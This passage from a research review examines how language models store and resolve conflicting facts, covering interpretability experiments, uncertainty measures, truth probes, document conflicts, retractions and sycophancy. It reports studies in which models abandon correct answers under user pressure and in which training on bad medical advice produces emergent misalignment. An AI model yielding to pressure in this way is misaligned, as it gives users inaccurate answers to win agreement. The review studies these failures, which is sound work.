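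Correcting the data later did not always help. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu took models trained on the false capitals and trained them further on the true ones. The models then favoured the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but picked it in only 10.8% of games, which is no better than guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements picked it in 88.4% of games after the same extra training. When the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was 82.7%.

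A model can also retain the gist of a falsehood without its details. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of various kinds, and 24 of them were charged with deliberately lighting fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on these posts and prompted it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. The claim that people had been arrested for arson appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Only 7 of those 15 answers included the number 183, so a check for that number would have missed the other 8.

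## Where does a language model hold conflicting facts, and does it register the conflict?

A belief base stores N and ¬N as separate entries that anyone can look up, but a language model trained on contradictory documents must produce both answers from the same weights. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou traced how this happens by fine-tuning four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half the people had one biography each, and the other half had two that disagreed about their university or employer. One biography of Niels Cavalli, for instance, named the University of Ukopnwm, and the other named the University of Ohfgrgr. The researchers also trained a clean twin of each model on only one biography per person.

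The names were nonsense, so the models were very unlikely to have already learned the answers. Each name also started with a different token, so the researchers could follow the probabilities of "Uk" and "Oh" through the network.

The model retained both answers after training, and each was among its top two in 74 to 89% of tests. Which answer ranked first often depended on the wording of the question. The researchers asked about each person in five wordings, and for 49 to 69% of the people with two biographies, some wordings produced one answer and others produced the other.

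These rival answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a person can attend two universities. Everyone in the comparison group had a single biography, so the experiment cannot distinguish a contradiction from two compatible facts, such as two degrees.

### Reading the layers

A model normally converts only its final vector into next-token probabilities. The *logit lens* applies the same conversion to the vector after an earlier layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, this is

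P_ℓ = softmax(W h_ℓ)

where W is the matrix that turns a vector into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. P_ℓ is roughly what the model would predict if it stopped after layer ℓ.

The researchers used entropy, −Σ p log p, to measure how spread out these probabilities were. Measured in bits, entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability and 1 if two tokens share it equally. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, entropy fell at a similar rate in the conflicted model and its clean twin until layer 40. After that, the clean twin's entropy kept falling towards 0, while the conflicted model's rose towards 1. The other three models followed a similar pattern.

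Pham and colleagues take this to mean that the model settles on a prediction early and encounters the rival answer only in the last layers. The logit lens may not support that conclusion, because it can only detect information in the form that the final layer uses and is less reliable in early layers. Both answers could be present much earlier in another form. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes newer tools meant to correct for this. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, and the J-lens estimates how a change in an intermediate vector would affect the final one. The conflict starts to show in the prediction at layer 40, but the weights that store the two facts may be elsewhere.

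### Swapping in the other answer

*Activation patching* tests a component's influence by replacing its output with one from another run. Suppose a model was trained on conflicting statements that Ada studied at Northfield and that she studied at Westbrook, and it answers "Westbrook" when asked. A researcher then prompts the model about Carl, whose only biography in the training data names Northfield. The researcher saves the output that one layer's attention adds to the vector just before the answer, substitutes it at the same point in the run about Ada, and lets the later layers run as usual. If the answer changes to "Northfield", that layer's attention output can influence which answer the model gives.

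Ada and Carl also differ in other ways, which adds noise. A cross-model version avoids this by taking the replacement from the clean twin's run on Ada's prompt, since Northfield is the only answer for her in the twin's training data. The researchers selected the roughly 500 people per model for whom the conflicted model gave the second biography's answer, and counted how often patching changed the answer to the first biography's. They then fine-tuned the models on passages with conflicting answers and repeated the test with real facts from *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The table gives the success rates of cross-model patching.

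| Model | Invented people: best layer | Invented people: 30 heads | Real facts: best layer | Real facts: 30 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 21% | 68% | 14% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62% | 81% | 43% | 53% |
| OPT 2.7B | 67% | 98% | 30% | 61% |
| Qwen3 4B | 59% | 92% | 27% | 35% |

The best layer to patch was always one of the last few. Patching 30 attention heads, about as many as one layer contains, worked better than patching a whole layer. But the researchers chose the heads from any layer, by how much each contributed to the unwanted answer, which may explain part of the advantage. Another method, JUICE, runs the model twice and amplifies the heads that favour the desired answer. It succeeded for 84 to 99% of the invented people and 48 to 78% of the real facts.

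The drop on real facts probably reflects pretraining, since the pretraining data may have included both answers many times. If so, even the "clean" twin isn't free of conflicting data. The heads were also less specialised with real facts. After the researchers removed those that contributed strongly to both answers, an average of 5 to 11 of the 30 remained for real facts, compared with 7 to 14 for invented people.

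High success rates show that late heads carry the answer, but not that they compare the two candidates and choose between them. Inserting a strong signal for Northfield just before the output would presumably also change the answer about someone with only one biography.

If models had a general mechanism for settling conflicts, the same heads should matter for many different people. Pham and colleagues found 5 heads in GPT-2 XL, and between 14 and 27 in the other models, that ranked among the top contributors in at least half of the conflicts. Patching these shared heads changed the answer for 5 to 52% of invented people and 3 to 29% of real facts, well below the rates for heads chosen case by case. The researchers suggest that separate circuits retrieve the two facts, and that the prompt determines which signal is stronger.

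This is evidence against an easily found shared mechanism rather than proof that none exists, because the interventions left out the feed-forward layers, which earlier research has linked to the recall of facts. Still, the result looks unlike belief revision. An AGM agent gives up a belief because it contradicts something the agent has accepted. Here, one answer outweighs the other, and nothing in the experiment indicates that the model has registered a conflict.

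### Uncertainty as a warning sign

If conflicting facts stored in a model make it uncertain, measuring its uncertainty might reveal them. Researchers usually measure this uncertainty with *semantic entropy*. They sample several answers to the same question, group those that mean the same thing, and calculate the entropy over the groups. If five of ten equally probable answers name Northfield and five name Westbrook, the entropy is 1 bit.

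Ignorance also raises entropy. A model that has never heard of Ada and splits its answers evenly among ten guesses has an entropy of 3.3 bits, more than the model with a real conflict. If it splits them evenly between two guesses, its entropy is exactly 1 bit, so no entropy threshold can separate ignorance from conflict.

Marjanović and colleagues tested semantic entropy on three kinds of fact. Static facts had no recorded edits on Wikidata, a public database, temporal facts had more than one, and disputable facts came from edits that Wikipedia's contributors had reversed on controversial pages. The table shows the average entropy when three 7-billion-parameter models answered from stored knowledge alone. (The values are larger than in the example because the formula uses the probabilities of complete answers, which can be very small.)

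| Model | Static | Temporal | Disputable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 17.7 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Mistral | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 10.4 |

The paper concludes that models have more internal conflict about facts that change or are disputed. These figures only weakly support that conclusion, because the differences are small and two of the six comparisons with static facts go slightly the other way. The models also answered only 7 to 13% of the static and temporal questions correctly, so a large part of the entropy may come from missing knowledge rather than conflict.

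Semantic entropy did not predict how much a passage with a different answer would shift Llama 2's responses on temporal facts (correlation 0.003). The number of Wikidata edits was a somewhat better predictor (−0.27), with responses tending to shift less on facts that had changed more often. *DYNAMICQA* calls for better measures of stored conflict, as does *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026).

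Low entropy doesn't guarantee that the data agree, because always picking the most probable answer hides even a close split. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that a model that gives the same wrong answer five times has a semantic entropy of zero. The result can also depend on which entropy is measured. In an example from *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters answered a multiple-choice question with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, which suggests complete certainty. But five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, with a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits.

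A model can also express uncertainty in words. Hase and colleagues note that a model could express 80% confidence in an answer by giving it a token probability of 0.8, or by giving a probability near 1 to a sentence that ends "I am 80% sure of it". If a model always replied that biographers disagree about Ada's university, it would describe the conflict accurately, but its semantic entropy would be zero.

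Researchers sometimes divide uncertainty into two kinds. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as coming from ambiguity or noise in the input, which a better model could not remove, and epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge, which more data might reduce. A stored conflict about Ada fits neither definition well. The question may be clear and the training data may include plenty about her, but checking the university's records could still settle the matter.

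A more promising approach is to look for conflict itself inside the network. Braun and colleagues compared a model's internal vectors on pairs of prompts designed to create different kinds of uncertainty without naming them, then used the J-lens to find the words that each difference favoured. Conflicting evidence gave "controversial" and "contentious", while missing information gave "cannot" and "unable". Models may therefore distinguish having too much evidence from having too little, as Belnap's values "both" and "neither" do. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) could usually tell from internal vectors whether documents in the context disagreed. But the conflict was in the prompt in both studies, so neither shows that a model registers a conflict between two things it learned months apart in training.

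### Probes for truth

A consistent reasoner that accepts a statement N should reject its negation, ¬N. To test whether a model's internal states are consistent in this way, researchers train a *probe*, usually a linear classifier. They feed the model statements labelled true or false, record its internal state as a vector h at the end of each, and find a direction θ and a constant β such that the score h·θ + β is high for true statements and low for false ones. If the probe has found a representation of truth, it should also work on negated statements, where adding "not" reverses the truth value.

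Levinstein and Herrmann reported that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on their negations. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute this failure to the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, including cities and inventors, and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four for Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. More capable models seem to treat negation more consistently, although the study counted any AUROC above 50%, the score for guessing, as a success.

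A probe that does worse than guessing on negations may have learned which words belong together. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both pair Paris with the right country, so a probe that tracks such pairings would rate both as true.

Many probes also assume that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one scale, so that support for N and support for ¬N always add to 1. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) tested this assumption on 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using separate probes for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which names two invented places. The directions for true and false were not opposites, and the statements that were neither had a distinct signal. Ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified these statements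 as true or false.

The third signal might partly reflect unfamiliar words rather than a lack of evidence, because every statement in that group contained invented names. The probe also has no category for statements where N and ¬N both have enough support, which is the case that matters most here. It counts N as true if support for N reaches a threshold, as false if support for ¬N reaches one, and as neither if both fall short. When the two levels of support don't have to add up to 1, both could reach their thresholds. A natural next experiment would be to apply such a probe to models trained on two conflicting biographies.

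Good results on one set of sentences may not carry over to another. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) rewords statements to look less like pretraining text without changing their meaning, and concludes that a model's representation of truth relies on superficial resemblance to that text. A probe could therefore score N and ¬N differently because one is phrased more familiarly.

### Agent, simulator or database?

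Whether two stored answers amount to inconsistent beliefs depends on what kind of thing a language model is. Hase and colleagues discuss three possibilities:

- An **agent** has one set of beliefs and should make them consistent. Training on human ratings pushes models in this direction by rewarding truthful answers that do not contradict each other.
- A **simulator** imitates the many authors of its training text. On this view, the beliefs belong to whichever author or character the model is imitating at the time.
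- A **database** stores what people put into it and has no aim of its own, so any inconsistency is its builders' responsibility.

Holding both N ("Ada studied at Northfield") and ¬N is a mistake only for an agent. A database can record "source 1 says N" and "source 2 says ¬N" without contradiction, because both records can be true. A simulator that continues one biographer's text with "Northfield" and another's with "Westbrook" has described both biographers correctly. The contradiction appears only when somebody asks where Ada *really* studied and the model has to answer without attributing the claim to anyone.

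Role-play is one way to test the simulator view. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin. They used a probe to score false claims that the character would have accepted, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. Prompting the model to play a character changed what it said but had little effect on the probe's scores for these claims.

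The researchers also tried three kinds of further training. They made the model assert a false claim, then tested whether it would stand by the claim when challenged and whether it would reason from it. On their scale, false statements score 0 on average and true statements score 1.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended when challenged | Used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
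| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities. It illustrates *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one kind of harmful answer makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

Under the strict simulator view, a model playing Darwin has only Darwin's beliefs, so it should represent the aether as real. Prompting and light training produced only small shifts, which counts against this view and suggests that one assessment of the facts persists across roles, although deeper training can change it. But that assessment need not be an agent's belief. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how likely a statement is to appear in text, and a database of common opinion would also score the aether low whoever was speaking. Modern sources also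 overwhelmingly agree that the aether doesn't exist, so the experiment can't show whether a model has a single assessment when its sources are evenly split.

The invented biographies test that case better, and there the models look more like a database with two records and no note of where either came from. The biographies named no source, so the models could not learn "source 1 says Ukopnwm". For widely reported facts, a model may retain some information about who said what, as the experiments with newspaper and novel styles suggested. The case for calling a model an agent is also stronger for models trained to be assistants than for the lightly fine-tuned ones in this study. The best description may therefore vary between models, and even between topics within one model.

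### Told true and told false

Belnap's values record what a computer has been told, so they seem well suited to a system that learns from text. The comparison holds in two respects. First, both reports about Cavalli remain retrievable after training. Second, the conflict stays local, since contradictions about half the people did little or no damage to answers about the rest. When Pham and colleagues asked about the 1,000 people with only one biography, three of the four conflicted models always gave the same top answer as their clean twins, and the fourth, GPT-2 XL, did so 86% of the time. The models need no paraconsistent logic for this, because they do not work out all the logical consequences of what they have learned.

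The comparison fails in other respects. Belnap's computer records "told true" and "told false" separately, and one report has the same effect as a thousand. A language model's probabilities for the next token must sum to 1, so more support for one answer leaves less for the others. Those probabilities depend on how often each claim appeared in the training data and in what style. Belnap's computer also has a fixed rule for negation, while the probe results suggest that language models, particularly smaller ones, handle negation less reliably.

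The most important difference for a user is that Belnap's computer can look up N, find the value "both", and report that its sources disagree, while the models with conflicting facts about Cavalli usually name one of the two universities when asked about him. A slight change in the question may make them name the other.

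## How do language models settle conflicts in the text they are given?

When a conflict is in the context rather than the weights, a language model can read both claims before it answers, and can often see who made them. It may have to choose between a document and its stored knowledge, or between two documents. Later in the conversation, someone may withdraw a claim that supported its answer, or simply insist that the answer is wrong.

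### A document against stored knowledge

Early experiments found that models often ignored the document. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, started with questions that a model answered correctly from a passage, then replaced the answer in the passage with another name. One altered passage stated that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When they asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany". They summarised such results in a memorisation ratio:

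M = p(old answer) / [p(old answer) + p(new answer)]

Here p is the fraction of altered passages for which the model gives that answer. Models trained on a general set of questions gave the old answer for up to 20% of altered passages, and those trained on questions about news articles did so for up to 75%. Even the first group rarely gave the new answer more than half the time, because many answers matched neither version. The ratio rose as model size increased from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

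These models were trained with one retrieved passage per question, and the passage didn't always contain the answer, so ignoring it sometimes helped. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) tested a model trained with several passages per question. When those passages reliably contained the answer, the model gave a memorised answer instead in less than 3.6% of cases on one set of questions and 8.5% on another. It relied more on memory when fewer passages contained the answer. Longpre and colleagues also almost eliminated this reliance on memory by including altered passages in the training data. The early models therefore seem to have learned how far to trust documents from how useful documents had been, which is roughly what a reasoner should do, but they wrongly applied the same distrust to passages that did contain an answer.

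### Does the wording matter?

More recent models respond to how a claim is phrased. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, phrased each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and showed them to 18 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. A model shown "London is the capital of France" counted as accepting the claim only if it answered "no" when asked whether Paris was the capital and "yes" when asked whether London was. They tested each model only on facts it had got right beforehand, and dropped two models that got too few right.

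Six wordings were significantly more persuasive than average across the models: talking as if to a child, commands ("Remember that …"), formal language, appeals to an authority, suppositions ("Suppose …") and emotional appeals. Four were significantly less persuasive: counterfactuals, reports of what someone believes ("My brother believes …"), hedged claims ("might be") and questions ("Isn't London …?").

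Some of these differences are sensible. A brother's opinion is weaker evidence than a reference book. The counterfactual "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" does not assert that London is the capital of France. A model that answers "yes" after "Suppose London is the capital of France" may only be answering within the supposition. But "Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London" gives no more reason to believe the claim than the plain sentence does. If more models accept the claim when it is worded this way, they violate the idea behind AGM's Extensionality postulate, that the wording of a new claim should make no difference.

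In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models accepted fewer of the false claims, which fits the trend that Longpre and colleagues found. Qwen3's assistant models accepted most of the false claims at every size. Instruction tuning generally made models more resistant, but it raised Qwen3 8B's acceptance rate by about 18 points. All the claims were false, however, so a model that ignored its context would have had the best results. That model would do worst under AGM's Success postulate, which requires an agent to accept every new claim. A fair test must also include claims that models should accept.

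### Does the source matter?

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, kept the claim fixed and changed its source. They gave difficult multiple-choice questions to four leading models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. Each prompt included an endorsement of a wrong answer that another model had found plausible. The models adopted this answer much more often when it came from an expert, a textbook or several agreeing sources than when it was only the user's opinion. They also adopted it more often as the source's stated accuracy record improved. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually chose the source's.

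A Bayesian would move in the same direction. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.95 that Ada studied at Northfield, or odds of 19 to 1. If a source with a reliability of 0.9 denies this, the odds fall to about 2 to 1 and the credence to 0.68, so the model should be less confident but give the same answer. If the source's reliability is 0.99, the credence falls to 0.16 and the answer should change. Whether the four models changed their answers too readily therefore depends on their initial confidence, which is usually unknown, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge.

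A lookup tool's answer was among the most persuasive kinds of evidence, but for most models, a user's statement that the tool had returned that answer was nearly as persuasive. This looks like a mistake. The user's statement should count for less because the user may have misreported the answer, and the tool may also be wrong.

### Document against document

Stored knowledge is less help when two documents disagree about something the model has never come across. Yang and colleagues built a dataset called ContextConflict with 5,781 examples of conflicting documents, about 70% of them taken unaltered from existing collections. It covers six types of conflict. In three of them, the model has to find one correct answer:

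- **Temporal:** One document places a researcher at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s. Another, from 2038, celebrates the researcher's 14 years at Macquarie University. Where was the researcher in 2030?
- **Misinformation:** Some of the documents are false. In one example, a true statement about a drug's effect on lung disease in mice appears with two invented ones.
- **Inferential:** The conflict appears only after several steps of reasoning. For some questions the correct answer is "uncertain", because different lines of reasoning lead to different conclusions.

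In the other three, the model has to write a balanced summary:

- **Ambiguity:** The documents describe different people with the same name, such as a musician and a rugby player both called Peter Cusack.
- **Granularity:** The documents are compatible but differ in detail, as when one names a syndrome and another the infection behind it.
- **Perspective:** The documents take different sides, for example on whether to lengthen the school day.

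The researchers estimated each document's contribution to a summary by adding the document to various combinations of the others and measuring how much this raised the summary's probability under a small separate model. The summary's imbalance score is 0 if all the documents contributed equally and 100 if only one contributed. With two documents, it is the difference between their percentage shares. The scores agreed only moderately with human ratings, about as well as two human raters agreed with each other.

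| Model | Temporal: correct | Misinformation: correct | Inferential: correct | Ambiguity: imbalance | Granularity: imbalance | Perspective: imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 61.5% | 43.6% | 26.1 | 20.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.9% | 54.6% | 44.3% | 24.3 | 22.9 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 38.6% | 42.4% | 20.5 | 25.9 | 33.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.5% | 51.4% | 44.1% | 31.9 | 23.8 | 31.0 |
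| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.2% | 51.8% | 35.7% | 39.8 | 21.8 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 38.4% | 27.7 | 30.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 27.5% | 24.8% | 41.5 | 34.4 | 36.9 |

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Most of the models did best on temporal conflicts, which disappear once the reasoner attaches a date to each claim, as Katsuno and Mendelzon recommended. GPT-5 still got about a third of them wrong. Inferential conflicts were harder, and no model got even half of them right. When lines of reasoning clash, the correct answer is to suspend judgement, as a sceptical reasoner would after dividing the premises into consistent subsets. These questions offer three options (true, false or uncertain), so guessing would be right a third of the time.

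The misinformation scores are harder to interpret. In the example about mice, two of the three statements are false, so counting sources gives the wrong answer, and the text has no reliability ratings. To answer correctly, a model would need to know something about the subject or notice something suspicious about the false statements. Its score therefore measures what it already knows as well as how it resolves conflicts.

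### The first document has an advantage

In the summaries, all seven models relied too heavily on whichever document came first. For Llama 3.1 8B, the first document accounted for 69% of the summary's content in ambiguity conflicts, where an even share among about three documents would be about a third. The figures were 38% for granularity and 35% for perspective, where there were roughly five documents. The first document still contributed 59%, 35% and 47% after the researchers shuffled the documents, so the models were not favoring it because the best document happened to come first.

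Belief merging treats the reports as an unordered collection, and its fairness postulate forbids favouring either of two sources. The models violate this postulate, and they also differ from an AGM agent, which gives priority to the latest claim. A claim's position is not a good guide to its truth if the documents are in the order a search engine returned them.

The models do represent many of these conflicts internally. Yang and colleagues used probes to tell conflicting sets of documents from consistent ones. For most types of conflict, the probes reached an AUROC above 85% in the middle or later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and they showed similar trends in GPT-OSS 20B. They detected temporal conflicts and ambiguity in earlier layers than inferential conflicts and misinformation.

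The researchers made the consistent sets by removing the documents that caused the conflict, so a probe could partly have been detecting the number of documents. But document count cannot fully explain the probes' success, because they did little better than chance on political news articles that disagreed only through emphasis and choice of facts, where the researchers had also removed documents. The probes did well on perspective conflicts where some documents openly affirmed a claim that others denied. Inferential conflicts that took several steps to find were also harder to detect than those visible in the final claims. The models seem to register a conflict between N and ¬N better than one like N, N→E and ¬E, where any two of the sentences are compatible.

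Noticing a conflict did not make the models weigh the documents evenly, so the researchers tried to correct the bias directly. For each example in a calibration set, they recorded the model's vector at a given layer after it read each document alone, and averaged these to get μ. They also recorded the vector c after it read all the documents together. If the model used the documents evenly, c should be close to μ, but in practice it leaned towards the first document. The steering method averages μ and c over the calibration set, computes the direction

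u = (μ − c) / ‖μ − c‖

and adds u to the model's vectors as it writes each token of an answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal conflicts, from 27.5% to 35.4% on misinformation and from 24.8% to 37.0% on inferential conflicts. It also made all three kinds of summary more balanced. The gains in GPT-OSS 20B were smaller, at 0.9, 4.2 and 10.0 points, and its granularity summaries became slightly less balanced. The researchers did not try the method on larger models.

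Because u is the same for every question, it contains no information about which document is right. It can stop a model from giving too little weight to the later documents, but the model still has to determine which documents to rely on.

### When somebody takes back a reason

Sometimes new information removes a reason for a belief without contradicting the belief. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested how ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters handle this. In their simplest task, the model must choose whichever of three candidates has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority. The model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and ask again. B is still the right choice, because B has the highest score. In a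 second version, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change.

All the models chose correctly at first. After the withdrawal, they averaged 93.1% accuracy when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. Park and colleagues found similar problems in two of three tasks adapted from existing datasets. FOLIO and ProofWriter test logical inference, and bAbI tests whether a model can tell where somebody is after a series of movements. The table gives average accuracy before and after the withdrawal, with and without a short written explanation before the final answer.

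| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay: answer only | Should change: answer only | Should stay: with reasoning | Should change: with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The 93.1% does little to show whether the models looked at the evidence again. A model could get every case right where the answer should change by ruling out B once B lost priority and picking the better of the other two, but it would then get every case wrong where the answer should stay the same. Qwen3 14B came close to this pattern, scoring 100% when the answer should change and 17.1% when it should not. Some of the written explanations contained this mistake. But Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.8% and 91.1%, so models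 of similar size can differ greatly in ways the averages don't show.

The high FOLIO score for changed answers may have a similar explanation. In that task, every answer that should change becomes "unknown", so a model that replied "unknown" after any withdrawal would get all of those cases right. This could also explain why the models did better on those cases than on the original questions.

Contraction on a belief base and a truth maintenance system would both avoid this mistake, because they keep a conclusion that still has other support, such as E when a professional register lists Ada as an engineer. In a ProofWriter example with the same structure, Anne is blue and kind, and both blue people and kind people are quiet. Without the fact that Anne is blue, it still follows that she is quiet. The models were right in 28.6% of such cases, though they had answered only about half of the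 original questions correctly.

In some of the other cases, the withdrawn statement had nothing to do with the answer. In one example, "Anna is a teacher" is withdrawn and the model is asked again whether Milo the cat is an animal. Changing the answer there also violates the idea behind Parikh's relevance axiom, that beliefs about one subject should not change when beliefs about an unrelated subject do. Models may change their answers partly because the question is repeated, since people in ordinary conversation often repeat a question when they think the first answer was wrong.

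Telling five of the models to reconsider the remaining evidence helped little. In cases where the answer should stay the same, it raised accuracy by 8.6 points on the priority task and by 3.2 points on average across the four tasks. General advice to answer carefully raised the average by 1.4 points. Written reasoning helped much more, as the table shows.

Fine-tuning had the largest effect. Park and colleagues trained the same five models on a few hundred to a thousand examples from each task. In cases where the answer should stay the same, average accuracy on new examples from that task rose by 31.5 to 53.2 points. On the priority task, every model then got at least 98.8% of these cases right. Every model also got at least 99.3% right when the answer should change, so the models had not just learned to repeat their earlier answers. But training on the priority task raised accuracy in the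 "should stay" cases by only 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter. For Llama 3.1 8B on FOLIO, it fell from 16.4% to 5.6%. The models mostly learned to handle withdrawals in one kind of problem rather than a general procedure for contraction.

### Evidence or pressure?

A user can also object to an answer without giving any reason. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) compared how four models respond to such pressure and to evidence, using four sets of questions. If a model's first answer was right, they named a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" If the first answer was wrong, they gave the model text that supported the right one, presented either as a reference note or as the user's own opinion.

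| Model | Drops a right answer under pressure | Corrects a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrects it when the note is the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

A model that gives in to pressure satisfies AGM's Success postulate, since it accepts the latest claim. Non-prioritised revision is a better standard here because it allows the agent to reject that claim. A user's opinion is still some evidence. If the model has a credence of 0.95 in its answer and a user with a reliability of 0.6 disagrees, its credence should fall to about 0.93. The model should still keep its answer, and its credence should hardly change if the same user repeats the objection. The two Llama models would have been justified in dropping about 70% of their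 right answers only if they had been very unsure of them.

When a language model shifts its answer towards a user's stated belief, researchers call it sycophancy, and often explain it as an attempt to win the user's approval. Shapira and colleagues tested that explanation by telling models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. The models also adopted unsupported claims from a neutral third party, though somewhat less often than from the user. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from models giving too much weight to claims in their context, whoever will read the answer.

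A model that resists users may also resist good evidence. Shapira and colleagues ran a test in which the suggested answer was right in half the cases, those where the model's own answer had been wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it hardly distinguished between the two sources and rejected many corrections it should have accepted. Sonnet 5 distinguished between them more clearly but deferred to users far too readily.

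Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to accept corrections. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep right answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, it then gave in 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes after a reference note 53.7 points less often. The same kind of training made Qwen3 8B, which had resisted pressure well from the start, give in more often on all four sets of questions.

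Experiments on models' weights suggest why sycophancy and updating on reliable sources are hard to separate. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, Shapira and colleagues identified the 1,000 weights that contributed most to sycophantic answers without being important for ordinary ones, and set them to zero. Both models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, textbooks and tools. When the researchers searched for the weights behind updating on reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. Repeating the search for sycophancy weights with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%, so the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights but not all.

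There is also evidence that a model can get better at both resisting pressure and accepting evidence. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the two together, it gave in to pressure less and corrected itself more on three of the four question sets. Before extra training, Qwen3 8B gave in far less than the other models but accepted reference notes only slightly less often.

These comparisons used different questions for pressure and evidence, since a model can't both have the right answer and need correcting. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) tests both on the same proposition, such as "The patient should receive antibiotics." Each scenario has four versions, with or without a relevant new fact and with or without somebody pressing for a conclusion. The effect of evidence is the change the fact produces, averaged over the versions with and without pressure, and the effect of pressure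 is the change pressure produces, averaged over those with and without the fact.

Guo and Cui tested Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 36 scenarios, and Gemma 3 12B on 12 of them. Differences between the models often depended on details such as the answer format, so a ranking of the models from one test may not hold in another. In some settings, instructions made a model comply less with pressure by moving its answers in the opposite direction. This is also an error, because a manager's demand for one conclusion is not evidence for the opposite one.

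*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) tests a related skill, which is keeping track of what a *user* believes over many conversations. With access to earlier conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following changes based on evidence and 0.61 for resisting drift without evidence, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. These are older models, and the drift score is flawed because its formula multiplies the change in the model's estimate by the actual change in the user's belief. If the user's belief does not change, the product is zero and the model gets a perfect score however far its estimate has moved.

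*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a remedy that needs no further training. Before the model reads the user's next message, it writes down its claims, the evidence for each and how confident it is. It can then check whether an objection adds evidence to what it recorded.

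## Does editing a model's weights revise its beliefs?

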